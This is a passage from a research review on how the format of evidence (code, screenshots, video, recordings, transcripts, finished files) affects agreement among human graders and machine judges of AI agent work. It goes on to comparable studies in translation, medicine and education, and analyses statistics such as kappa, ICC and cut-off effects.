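| All the evidence, including the video | 52.9% | 54.6% | 61.6% |

These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which would be 50% if there were no ties, so 61.6% is modest. The 2.9-point gap between code alone and code with a screenshot may also be noise, because the margin of error on each overall percentage is at least three points. That margin is based on 792 comparisons, six among the four pages for each request.

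The gain in functionality is much larger, about 21 points between one screenshot and the full evidence. Yang and colleagues attribute it to faults that a still image doesn't show. For pages that simulate something, the judge with one screenshot matched people in 73.4% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 46.7% on functionality. The screenshots often looked complete even when the simulated physics didn't respond to the user. In a Super Mario game, the judge at first gave functionality 8 out of 8 because the code contained all the expected features. After the video showed that the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap, the judge lowered the score to 7.

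More evidence didn't always help. On interactive pages, adding a screenshot to the code reduced the match on aesthetics from 52.4% to 29.6%. On static pages, the screenshot raised the match from 51.0% to 55.0%, slightly above the 54.5% that the judge reached with all the evidence. Ties may explain part of the fall on interactive pages, because a judge that gives two pages the same score counts as wrong whenever people prefer one of them.

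The timing of the judgement affected agreement with people on the overall ranking more than the format did. When the judge scored the page at every step of the session, it matched people in 40.6% of overall comparisons, 21 points lower than when it scored only at the end. Showing the judge the full evidence instead of code alone added 7.8 points. If a study changes the format and the scoring procedure together, an effect of the procedure could easily be mistaken for an effect of the format.

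In this experiment, the human verdicts stayed the same and only the machine judge's evidence changed. The results show that a machine judge agrees more with people when it can watch the page in use. They don't show whether two people would agree with each other more after seeing a screenshot or a video. Two graders who saw only a picture of the Mario game might both miss the short jump and pass the game, as in the model of missed failures. If they watched the video, they might disagree about how serious the short jump is.

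### Prompts and the videos made from them

In a study of AI video, people judged two formats. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation*, wanted to know whether prompt enhancers could be evaluated by judging only the written prompt. A prompt enhancer is an AI system that expands a short request into detailed instructions for a video generator, such as camera angles, timing and sound. Researchers usually evaluate enhancers by judging the generated videos, which is slow and expensive.

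The researchers recruited 60 experts, who compared pairs of enhanced prompts and pairs of the resulting videos without knowing which system had produced which. For each pair, the experts decided which was more faithful to the request, which was more consistent and which offered better direction. They could also answer "both good" or "both bad". The researchers combined these choices into rankings of the systems and compared the rankings with the scores of a machine judge that had been given only the prompts.

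The table covers videos made from text alone. For these, the researchers ranked eleven systems, counting the unenhanced original request as a system. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Machine scores of prompts compared with | Faithfulness | Consistency | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ranking from prompts | 0.955 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
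| Human ranking from videos by Wan3.0 | 0.845 | 0.827 | 0.945 |
| Human ranking from videos by MiniMax-H3 | 0.809 | 0.864 | 0.936 |

On faithfulness, the machine's scores matched the human ranking of videos less well than the human ranking of prompts. One explanation is that a video generator can ignore part of a faithful prompt, so the experts see an error that isn't in the text. On consistency and direction, the scores matched the video ranking slightly better, but the differences are small. With eleven systems, swapping two adjacent systems in otherwise identical rankings lowers the correlation by 0.009.

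For videos that started from an image or from several reference files, every correlation was 1.000, but the rankings contained only four systems in one task and three in the other, so they could more easily match by chance. A random order would be correct once in 24 attempts with four systems and once in six with three.

These correlations describe how well a machine matched people. Shao and colleagues give no coefficient for agreement between the experts, but their results do limit how far the two human rankings could differ. If two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same third ranking, their correlation with each other must satisfy

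r₁₂ ≥ r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

For faithfulness and the Wan3.0 videos, r₁ is 0.955 and r₂ is 0.845, so the human rankings from prompts and from videos correlated at 0.65 or higher. The minimum correlation is 0.72 for direction but only 0.35 for consistency. So the experts as a group ranked the systems in a broadly similar order in both formats on faithfulness and direction, and possibly on consistency.

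Group rankings can be similar even when individuals disagree a lot. Each expert judged about 50 pairs in the text-only task, which gave roughly 3,000 choices in total. Combining that many choices cancels out much of the disagreement, as averaging scores does. The researchers also removed experts who significantly favoured the left or right side of the screen.

As with Cookie, the scoring procedure had a large effect. When a machine judge scored the prompts without the researchers' list of 24 criteria, its scores correlated with the human ranking of prompts at only 0.618, 0.464 and 0.527.

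### Written answers and working interfaces

In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people compare chatbot answers with small applications that an AI model had built for the same question. If someone asks how to learn the piano, a chatbot would normally give several paragraphs of advice, while the application might be a practice tool that responds to what the user plays. Three graders compared each pair, and 428 people took part.

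Fleiss's kappa was 0.525, but this figure covers all the comparisons, including those between two generated interfaces, so it can't show whether people agree more about text or about interfaces. The content also differed between the two formats, so graders weren't seeing the same work in each. The researchers reviewed graders who agreed little with the others and excluded those who seemed careless, which was sensible quality control but may have raised kappa.

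The study does show that format can influence verdicts. Graders preferred interfaces built by Claude 3.7 to the same model's text answers in 84% of cases. Many acknowledged that both answers were reasonable but found the interface more professional. Of the comments about credibility and professionalism, 86.5% favoured the interface.

People also seem to differ in the format they like. In a second experiment, 76 participants each supplied five questions of their own and compared a chat answer with a generated interface for each one. They preferred the interface 50.8% of the time and the chat answer 41.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. Twenty-three participants preferred the interface for at least four of their five questions, and fourteen preferred the chat answer that often. If all participants had been equally likely to choose a given format, about fifteen would have preferred the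 interface that often and about seven the chat answer. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since people who ask for emotional support and people who ask for data analysis may need different things. But if part of it is personal taste, graders who compare outputs in different formats will sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to the content. Evaluators could reduce this problem by converting the outputs to a common format before grading, but that would hide what makes an interface useful.

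Chen and colleagues also compared people with a machine judge. The judge received the code and screenshots of the interfaces, while the people used the interfaces live. It agreed with the human preferences 69.0% of the time. The difference in evidence may have contributed to the disagreements, but the researchers didn't test the judge with live interfaces. The figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers' own system won between 69% and 84% of the majority votes in the three main comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have done about as well.

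### Sentences and whole documents

Machine translation researchers faced the question of format earlier. Graders had traditionally scored translated sentences one at a time, without the surrounding text. This is quick, but a sentence can read well alone and still be wrong in context, for example if it uses "he" for a character identified elsewhere in the story as a woman.

In *On the Same Page?* (2020), Sheila Castilho compared how much professional translators agreed when they assessed machine translations as isolated sentences and when they gave each whole document a single score. They agreed less on whole documents, although seeing the full text prevented some of the mistakes they made when judging sentences out of context.

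The two arrangements differed in both how much context translators saw and how much text each score covered. Castilho separated these two factors in a follow-up, *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (2021), by having translators score individual sentences while they could see the rest of the document. Agreement was good in this arrangement but remained very low when translators gave one score per document, so the extra context was not the main source of disagreement.

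A single score for a long text would be less reliable for at least two reasons. Graders may disagree about how much a serious error in one paragraph matters when the rest is good. Documents also tend to differ less from each other than sentences do, because good and bad sentences partly cancel out. For example, if sentence quality and a grader's error each have a variance of 1, the ICC for one grader is 0.50. If each document has 20 sentences of independent quality, the variance between document averages is only 1/20, or 0.05. Even if the grader's error variance falls to 0.25 for a whole document, the ICC is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 0.17.

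The same reasoning suggests that graders of a long agent run would agree more if they scored specific parts of it with the full transcript available than if they gave the run one overall score. This is an inference from translation, and it may not hold for agent runs. A transcript can take hours to read, while a translated article may take minutes, so the context that helps a translator could overwhelm someone grading an agent.

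### The comparisons side by side

Of the studies in the table, only Castilho's measured agreement between people separately for each format, and they concern translated text.

| Study | What varied | Who was compared | How agreement moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof | Transcript, report on the transcript, or both | Two machine judges | Highest with the report alone, lowest with the transcript alone |
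| Yang and colleagues | Code, code with one screenshot, or full evidence with video | A machine judge and people | Highest overall with the full evidence; on aesthetics, lower with one screenshot than with code alone |
| Shao and colleagues | Written prompts or the resulting videos | A machine judge and pooled human rankings | Lower for videos on faithfulness, slightly higher on consistency and direction |
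| Chen and colleagues | Chat answers or live interfaces, with different content | Three people per pair | Unknown, because one kappa covers all the comparisons |
| Castilho (2020 and 2021) | Isolated sentences, sentences in context, or whole documents | Professional translators | Good for sentences in context, lowest for one score per document |

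## How well do graders agree on recorded agent runs and finished files?

Most evaluations show human graders the AI's work in only one format, usually a recording of an agent's run or the files it produced. They can't show how format affects agreement, but they do show how well graders agree in practice. Published figures range from a kappa of 0.36 to a raw agreement of 94.4%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers asked graders and how they measured agreement.

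### Recorded runs with two graders each

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a machine judge that uses screenshots and logged actions to decide whether a web agent did its task. To test it, the team from Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase compiled CUAVerifierBench, a collection of agent runs graded by people. One part contains 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, on tasks from the benchmark introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*. Browserbase's graders practised on 10 runs with known answers, and then two of them independently graded each of the 106 runs, except that three runs seem to have had a third grader.

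For each run, the graders received the task, the recording and a multi-part rubric with the scores left blank. They answered three questions:

- Outcome: would a reasonable user consider the task done?
- Process: did the agent carry out the task well?
- Rubric score: what share of the rubric's points, from 0 to 1, did the agent earn?

Outcome and process scores can differ. If a website requires a login the agent doesn't have, and the agent reports the problem clearly, it can earn full marks for process. The outcome is still a failure because the user didn't get what they asked for.

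At this stage the graders were blind to the machine judge's verdict. The table compares the two graders' grades on the 103 runs that had exactly two graders.

| Blind judgement | Runs with different verdicts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 21 | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, yes or no | 28 | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process, rubric score of at least 0.8 | 32 | 68.9% | 0.36 |

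Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective than judging outcome. Their data point that way, but agreement on the two yes-or-no questions differs by only seven runs, and each kappa, based on 103 runs, has a margin of error of about ±0.17.

Whether an agent succeeded is also partly a matter of judgement. Rosset and colleagues mention a user who asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place. Graders may disagree on whether to accept an answer that omits the secondary venue in Mexico City. In another case, an agent might book a restaurant through a different website from the one the user requested. Under their guidelines, graders should give priority to the user's main intention and forgive small flaws, but they still have to decide which flaws count as small.

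### How a cut-off creates disagreements

Agreement between the two graders looks better in their original rubric scores than after those scores are converted to success or failure. The original scores had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. When the researchers counted scores of 0.8 or more as successes and lower scores as failures, kappa was 0.36.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to find the price of a window seat on an AirAsia flight. It earned 10 of 13 points, or 0.77, including only one of the four points for reporting the price. A grader who gave two points for that item would reach 11 of 13, or 0.85, and that one point would change the result from failure to success. Graders who gave 0.10 and 0.75 would count as agreeing because both scores are failures, even though they judged the run very differently.

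Two graders whose scores differ by the average amount, 0.21, land on opposite sides of the cut-off whenever the midpoint of their scores is between about 0.70 and 0.90. The number of disagreements therefore depends on how many runs are close to the cut-off as well as on how consistent the graders are.

A standard result in statistics gives a rough idea of how much agreement the cut-off hides. If both graders' scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, and the cut-off is at the median, the expected kappa is:

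κ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

For a correlation of 0.62, the formula gives a kappa of 0.43, or lower if the cut-off is far from the median. This is only a rough guide because rubric scores rarely follow a bell curve, but it suggests that the cut-off accounts for most of the gap between 0.62 and 0.36. The correlation also slightly overstates agreement because it ignores differences in how strict the graders are.

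Asking graders directly for a yes or no produced four fewer disagreements than converting their scores to pass or fail at a cutoff of 0.8. The graders may not have shared the researchers' idea of a pass mark. Someone who gives a run 0.75 might still think the agent did well enough.

### What changed when graders saw the machine's verdict

In the informed grading stage, which followed the blind stage, the graders saw the Universal Verifier's verdict, rubric scores and reasoning, and stated whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%). In 31 cases, a grader changed a success to a failure after the verifier had identified a problem. In two others, a grader changed to a success to match the verifier's verdict, and in the last, a grader who had matched the verifier's verdict changed to the opposite one.

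The number of runs on which the graders disagreed about the outcome fell to 18. Rosset and colleagues give the earlier number as 22 in one passage and 21 in another, probably because 22 is out of all 106 runs and 21 is out of the 103 with two graders. Raw agreement rose, and they describe the change as a slight improvement in agreement, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

The next table shows how both can be true. The counts of joint passes and joint failures are reconstructed from the published percentages and kappas, so they may be off by one or two.

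| Outcome verdicts on 103 runs | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | about 29 | about 16 |
| Both graders fail | about 53 | about 69 |
| Different verdicts | 21 | 18 |
| Raw agreement | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 53% | about 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.53 |

As successes became rarer, chance agreement rose by about ten points and raw agreement by only three, so kappa went down.

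The fall also reflects a change in which verdicts the graders agreed on. When one grader failed a run, the chance that the other had failed it too rose from about 83% to 88%, while the equivalent figure for passes fell from about 73% to 64%. The figure for passes matters more to someone collecting successful runs, for example to train another agent. However, a change of 0.04 in kappa is well within the margin of error, so the study doesn't establish that agreement rose or fell.

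The 31 changes to "failure" reduced the number of disagreements by only three or four. A change removes a disagreement if the other grader had already failed the run, but creates one if the other grader still passes it. The same thing happened with process. Graders changed 25 verdicts, 24 of them towards the machine's, but the number of disagreements among runs with two graders stayed at 28, and kappa fell from 0.45 to 0.40.

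### Better evidence or deference?

The changes may have occurred because the machine judge pointed out evidence that the graders had missed, or because the graders deferred to the judge.

One grader's written comments support the first explanation. This grader had given too much credit to runs that "looked mostly correct" and described four of them:

- An agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user.
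- An agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 applied the right filters, then chose a car although a cheaper one was visible in the results.
- An agent listed services at UPS pick-up points that no screenshot showed. The grader had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services.
- An agent filtered for weekly house cleaning on one website but recommended a cleaner from another source, without confirming that weekly visits were available.

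A grader could recognise all four problems by checking the recording, without trusting the machine. The problems also resemble the polished but wrong work that misled participants in the oversight studies described earlier. But these examples come from one person, and the researchers selected them for publication.

The verdicts also suggest that graders didn't simply defer to the machine. Both graders saw the same machine verdict, so if they had always followed it, they would have agreed on every run. By a rough reconstruction, there were about 55 cases in which a grader had passed a run that the machine failed. Graders changed their verdict in 31 of these cases and kept it in the other 24 or so. Nearly all the changes were from pass to fail, but this isn't suspicious in itself, because the machine passed only about 15 of the 106 runs and most of the disagreements were over runs that graders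 had passed.

Studies of text labelling show that graders may well still be deferring to a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labelled transcripts with and without suggestions from a language model. Their agreement with the model was 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them. The researchers attributed the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point one is given. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that all five graders were also significantly more likely to choose the same labels as one another when GPT-4's labels were already filled in.

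Two other studies give less reason to worry that a model's labels sway graders. Student graders in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of the model's suggestions, and the researchers thought them less prone to accept its errors. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two graders labelled the emotions in 40 short texts with a model's labels visible and agreed 70–80% of the time. When the labels were hidden, they agreed only slightly less often and took about 50% longer. But with only two graders and 40 texts, a moderate anchoring effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

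Graders who deferred to the Universal Verifier would sometimes change a correct pass to a fail, because the verifier is strict. In a separate set of 140 runs, it failed 32% of those that Microsoft's in-house experts had passed.

Many of the changes were probably real corrections, and some were probably deference to the machine. The study can't show the proportions, because no graders took a second look without seeing the machine's verdict, and none were shown a deliberately wrong verdict.

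Whether graders had seen the Universal Verifier's verdicts affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, Rosset and colleagues compare the verifier's kappa of 0.58 with a kappa of 0.53–0.57 between graders. But the 0.58 is based on verdicts the graders gave after seeing the verifier's. Against the blind verdicts, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, clearly below the 0.57 between graders at the same stage. The claim is better supported for process, where the verifier's kappa with the combined blind scores was 0.43, similar to the 0.36–0.45 between graders. Using the informed labels also gives the verifier an advantage in comparisons with other machine judges, because the graders never saw those judges' verdicts.

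### Earlier studies of recorded runs

*AgentRewardBench* reported higher agreement a year earlier. Six web-agent researchers graded 1,302 runs, usually with one researcher per run. A second researcher graded only GPT-4o's runs on 100 WebArena tasks, and the two agreed on whether a run succeeded in 89.3% of cases. The researchers judged 42.3% of the runs in the main test portion successful. If both graders passed runs at that rate, kappa would be about 0.78.

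This is well above the 0.57 in CUAVerifierBench, but these graders were specialists, knew the tasks, and could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough. The runs were also different, so we can't tell how much any of these advantages mattered.

Rosset and colleagues later had an outside expert re-examine 30 runs that the graders for *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful. The expert disputed eight of them (27%), although with only 30 runs the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. In one disputed run, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a mobile screenshot. A second expert from the original team would have disputed about 13% of successes, assuming that when two of those experts disagreed, either was equally likely to have marked the run successful.

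So graders in one team may share a standard that outsiders don't. However, the re-check is weak evidence about which standard is better. One person did it, using the Microsoft team's own guidelines, and looked only at successes, so it could find passes that should have been failures but not the reverse. For the same reason, the 27% is the share of claimed successes that the expert rejected, not a false positive rate in the usual sense, although Rosset and colleagues call it one.

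*WebVoyager* (2024), an early study of agents on live websites, is often cited for a kappa of 0.70, a figure it reports for two different comparisons. Fleiss's kappa among the human graders was 0.7 before they discussed their verdicts. On 300 tasks, Cohen's kappa between the machine judge, GPT-4V, and the graders' final agreed verdicts was also 0.70.

The automated judge's result hasn't carried over to later runs. Rosset and colleagues used the same judging method with GPT-4o on their 140 in-house runs and found a kappa of 0.31 with human verdicts. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that a main weakness of the method is that it is misled by false claims in agents' final answers. Human graders may also find newer agents' mistakes harder to spot, but nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the study.

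Two of these research groups and one other varied the evidence they provided, but only for machine judges. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of agent runs and matched the human preference in 79% of cases when given only the text record, 68% when also given animated images of the screen, and 48% when given the images alone. The test used 25 tasks, so the gap between 79% and 68% is about three tasks. In *AgentRewardBench*, when a smaller model judged a run successful, it was right 64.5% of the time with the final screenshot, 61.5% with a text description of the page, and 62.1% with both. Rosset and colleagues chose the most relevant screenshots for each rubric item, partly to avoid overloading the machine judge.

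*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of evidence missing from a recording. A run can look successful even though the agent never saved its edits. The paper's machine judge inspects recordings step by step, but for 23% of the WebArena runs this didn't settle the verdict, and the judge used its first impression instead. When it could inspect the device, reading the stored files let it decide more cases without adding false passes. Graders who receive the finished file can make the same kind of check.

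### Finished files

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared files made by AI models with files made by professionals. The files came from tasks in 44 occupations and included spreadsheets, slides, legal documents and engineering drawings. Experienced members of each occupation saw the request and any reference files, and ranked the unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

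The published agreement between experts is 70.8%, but this isn't the share of identical verdicts. The researchers coded a preference for the AI's file as 1, a preference for the professional's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and then calculated:

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Agreement is measured by comparing two experts' verdicts on the same file. If one expert prefers the AI's file and the other calls it a tie, that counts as half an agreement, so the share of identical verdicts could be anywhere from 42% to 71%, depending on how many ties there were.

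Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because the study's scores are ordered. But both measures have versions for ordered scores, and their correction for chance would have been useful. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers attribute this to those models' files being easier to tell apart from professional work, but chance could produce the same pattern. GPT-4o's files beat the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, and GPT-5's did in 39.0%. Ignoring ties, two experts who picked winners at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time about GPT-4o and 52% of the time about GPT-5.

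Experts may also have disagreed because they valued different things. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An accountant who cares most about correct totals and one who cares most about a presentable report could examine the same spreadsheets equally carefully and prefer different ones.

The researchers later asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were in comparisons it had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's file was better. The experts knew the earlier verdict, because that answer was labelled as disagreement with the original grader. If the verdict influenced them, 23% understates how often they would have disagreed without knowing it.

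In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) also had people grade finished files, but asked them whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The 240 projects came mostly from freelance workers and included animations, architectural plans and games. Graders saw the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's work and the AI's work. The researchers had tried detailed rubrics but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They instead had three graders each make a single overall judgement and took the majority vote.

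The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but the best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of projects acceptably, and the six main agents averaged about 1.75%. Two people who each accepted 3% of the files at random would agree 94.2% of the time. If the 94.4% is an average over pairs of graders, these acceptance rates imply a kappa of about 0.14 to 0.36. Kappa could be somewhat higher, because the researchers audited the accepted files and may have rejected some that the majority had passed.

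Many files were obviously corrupted, incomplete or poor. The high agreement figure shows that people can recognise such work, but it is little evidence of whether they would agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex files.

The graders also compared the work of two AI agents and said which was better, or that neither was. They gave the same answer in 56.9% of cases, against 33% expected if all three answers were equally likely. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one grader chose a winner and the other called a tie.

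### Why the figures can't be ranked

| Study | What people graded | Question | Raw agreement | Share judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, blind stage | Recorded runs | Is the task done? | 79.6% | about 38% |
| *AgentRewardBench* | Recorded runs | Did the agent reach the goal? | 89.3% | about 42% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Finished files | Is the AI's file better than the professional's? | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | 12.5% for GPT-4o, 39.0% for GPT-5 |
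| Mazeika and colleagues, acceptance | Finished files | Would a client accept the AI's work? | 94.4% | 0.8–2.5% |
| Mazeika and colleagues, comparison | Finished files | Which AI's work is better? | 56.9% | Does not apply |

The highest and lowest agreement figures in the table are both for finished files, and both come from a study by Mazeika and colleagues. When the study asked graders whether a client would accept the work, almost every answer was no. When it asked which of two inadequate files was better, graders had to make a finer distinction and choose among three answers. Agreement was more than 37 points lower on the second question, although the format of the work was nearly the same.

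The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. If Mazeika and colleagues had given half credit for ties, as Patwardhan and colleagues did, their 56.9% would have been about 75.5%, above the 70.8% for the professional files. This assumes that the 5.9% of opposite choices refers to pairs of graders.

Correcting for prevalence changes the order again. The estimated kappa is about 0.78 for *AgentRewardBench*, 0.57 for the blind stage of CUAVerifierBench and 0.14–0.36 for acceptance of freelance work, which had the highest raw agreement of the three. These kappas don't fairly rank recordings against files either, because the graders and the time they spent also differed. The graders ranged from contractors with 10 practice runs to specialists in the field, and they spent from an average of 11 minutes on a freelance project to more than an hour on a professional one.

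## What have medicine and education found about rating live, from recordings and from transcripts?

Medical schools, psychiatric clinics and language examiners have long had people grade human performance, and recordings let researchers show graders the same performance in several formats. The format often changed how high the scores were. There is less evidence about whether it changed how much graders agreed, and the clearest drop in agreement came when people judged empathy from a transcript.

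### Agreement within a format and between formats

Researchers in these fields report two figures that are easy to confuse. One is agreement within a format, such as whether two graders who both watch a video give the same scores. The other is agreement between formats, such as whether a score given from a video matches a score given in the room. Many clinical studies report only agreement between formats, but that figure also depends on how reliable the graders are within each format:

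r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability in format 1 × reliability in format 2)

Here r(true) is the correlation the two formats would have if graders made no errors. If a single grader's reliability is 0.50 in both formats, scores from one grader in each format will correlate at 0.50 at most, even if the formats convey the same information. A low correlation between formats may therefore reflect only disagreement between graders. A high correlation is more informative because, assuming graders' errors are independent, it requires them to be reliable in both formats.

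Agreement also depends on whether graders saw the same performance. A recording gives every grader the same performance, but a patient interviewed a second time, by telephone or video call, may answer differently because they feel worse that day or remember the questions.

### Losing the picture and the voice

Nicolai, Demmel and Farsch (2010), in *Effects of mode of presentation on ratings of empathic communication*, randomly assigned 100 volunteers to watch a video of a simulated medical interview, listen to the audio or read a transcript, and then rate the clinician's empathy. The volunteers who read the transcript gave lower ratings and had lower inter-rater reliability. A likely reason is that they had to imagine the clinician's tone, so one reader might take "I see" as sympathetic and another as dismissive.

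This experiment is close to a direct test of how format affects agreement, but it used only one interview. Because the volunteers rated a single clinician, the reliability figure can't measure how well graders tell good clinicians from poor ones. It presumably reflects whether the volunteers agreed on that clinician's strengths and weaknesses.

Losing only the picture may affect agreement less. In *Comparison of audio vs. audio + video* (Gionfriddo, Branda and colleagues, 2018), four trained graders scored how well doctors involved patients in decisions during 15 cancer consultations. Two graders watched each consultation on video with sound, and the other two only listened. Agreement was about 60% with video and 58% with sound alone, but each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The scores did change, averaging 21.8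 out of 100 from audio and 17.5 from video.

Examiners in an English speaking test gave lower scores from audio recordings than they did live or from video. Nakatsuhara, Inoue and Taylor (2017), in *An investigation into double-marking methods*, studied the speaking part of IELTS, a widely used test of English. Six trained examiners scored 36 students. For each part of the test, one examiner scored a student live, two scored an audio recording and two scored a video. After adjustment for each examiner's strictness, the average score out of 9 was 5.22 live, 5.16 from video and 4.81 from audio. IELTS rounds scores down to the nearest half band, so an average student would have received a 5 live or from video and a 4.5 from audio.

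The examiners said the video helped them understand what students were saying and why they hesitated. A listener with only the audio can't tell whether a silent student is searching for a word or thinking about the question.

Nakatsuhara and colleagues report how far the scores in each format departed from what their statistical model predicted, but they don't give an agreement coefficient for each format. A value of 1 means that scores varied as much as predicted, and higher values mean more erratic scoring. The values were 1.09 live, 1.01 from video and 0.91 from audio. The examiners were stricter when they worked from audio, but there is no sign that they were less consistent.

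Format didn't affect every examiner in the same way, though. Examiner D was harsher than Examiner A by roughly a third of a band when they worked from audio, but A was very slightly harsher when they worked from video. These figures are rough conversions of the published estimates, and other pairs of examiners might show the opposite pattern. Still, they show that a change of format can bring two graders closer together or move them further apart, depending on who they are.

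Equal average scores don't show that graders agree. If one grader gives two students 50 and 70 and another gives them 70 and 50, the averages are identical, but the graders disagree about both students. *eOSCE stations live versus remote evaluation and scores variability*, a study at a Paris medical school, compared examiners' live scores for students' online clinical skills exams with a second evaluation from recordings. The two sets of scores showed no systematic difference at any of the three exam stations. The researchers concluded that remote evaluation was as reliable as live evaluation, which is more than equal averages can show. The study's more useful finding is that differences between graders accounted for 17–33% of the variation in scores, depending on the station.

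### Which items depend on voice and image?

The evidence only partly supports the idea that graders can score what was said equally well in any format but have trouble with warmth, tone and pace without the voice or picture. In the IELTS study, examiners gave lower scores on every criterion when they had only the sound.

| Criterion | Live | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5.32 | 5.06 | 4.91 |
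| Vocabulary | 5.05 | 5.08 | 4.63 |
| Grammar | 5.05 | 5.09 | 4.63 |
| Pronunciation | 5.29 | 5.27 | 4.85 |

Scores for vocabulary and grammar fell about as much as scores for pronunciation, even though an audio recording preserves the words that these two criteria assess. Examiners may have understood less without seeing the speaker's face, or a worse general impression may have lowered all four scores. Fluency was the only criterion on which examiners also gave significantly lower scores from video than live.

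The cancer consultations were similar in this respect. The scores that changed most between audio and video were for giving information and for drawing attention to the available options, which both concern content. Scores for supporting the patient barely changed, but they averaged less than 0.4 out of 4 in both formats, so they had little room to fall.

Earlier studies reviewed by Gionfriddo and colleagues had mixed results. When graders rated the emotional tone of nursing care, only the "patronising" item differed significantly between formats, with higher scores from audio. In a study of simulated cancer consultations, agreement between codes assigned from audio and from video was high, with a kappa of 0.72 for the function of what people said and 0.77 for its content.

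In psychiatric interviews, agreement differs more clearly between items. *Psychometric properties of the Clinical Assessment Interview for Negative Symptoms (CAINS)* compared live and video ratings of patients with depression. The ICC between the two formats was 0.98 for items on motivation and pleasure, which depend mainly on what patients say about their relationships, work and hobbies, and 0.81 for items on expression, which depend on how patients look and sound. Graders may find expression harder to judge in any format. Video preserves the face and the voice, so lost evidence is probably not the main reason for the lower figure. A single rating of the patient's overall condition had the lowest ICC, 0.71, which fits the finding from machine translation that graders agree less on one score for a whole document.

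Raters can agree on a total score while disagreeing on particular items. Psychiatrists often measure depression with the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, which has ten items worth up to six points each. In *Feasibility of remote interviews in assessing disease severity*, a study of 59 Japanese patients, total scores from remote and in-person interviews had an ICC of 0.886. Hermens, Adèr and colleagues (2006) point out in *Administering the MADRS by telephone or face-to-face* that only one of the ten items, "apparent sadness", is based purely on observation. The total could stay almost the same even if interviewers rated that item quite differently on a screen than in person. The overall ICC also doesn't show that agreement was lower for patients with more severe depression.

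*Evaluation of Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) Administered via Videoconference* reports a similar pattern for a memory and thinking test, which 44 mostly elderly patients took both face to face and by video call on a mobile phone. The ICC for the total was 0.89, but kappa was only 0.33 for the language section and 0.44 to 0.69 for the others. A kappa isn't directly comparable with an ICC, and a section worth a few points is less reliable than a total. The patients also took the test twice, so some of the differences may come from their performance rather than the scoring. Even so, a clinic that looked only at the total would miss the lower agreement on the language section.

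Reviewers have nevertheless been positive about video calls. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* cites a meta-analysis by Hyler and colleagues, who concluded that objective psychiatric assessments were as accurate by video call as in person. They may well be right about structured scales as a whole, but this doesn't show that every item on those scales can be rated as accurately by video.

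### Lessons, and parts of therapy sessions

Graders who watch a video of the same lesson can still disagree. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed scores for recorded mathematics lessons in about 300 American classrooms. The 63 graders had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. Yet the correlation between two graders' scores was only 0.27 for the quality of the teacher's explanations and 0.32 for how the teacher dealt with students' errors. Across all 13 items, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.47.

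Hardy also looked at machine judges given only the transcripts. On every item, those trained on lesson transcripts agreed with a human grader more closely than another human grader did. For the teacher's explanations, the correlation was 0.46 between model and human and 0.27 between two humans. A model trained on many graders' scores can do this by averaging out their individual quirks. If two people's scores correlate at 0.27, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would correlate with either person's scores at only √0.27, or about 0.52.

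Hardy also measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between teachers. For explanations, this was 15% for human graders and 0% for the trained models. The models may have learned which features of a transcript tend to accompany high scores, without measuring how well the teacher explains things. The results therefore don't establish that a transcript contains nearly everything graders need to score explanations. They also can't show how well two people would agree if they both read the transcripts, because the human graders watched videos and only the models read transcripts.

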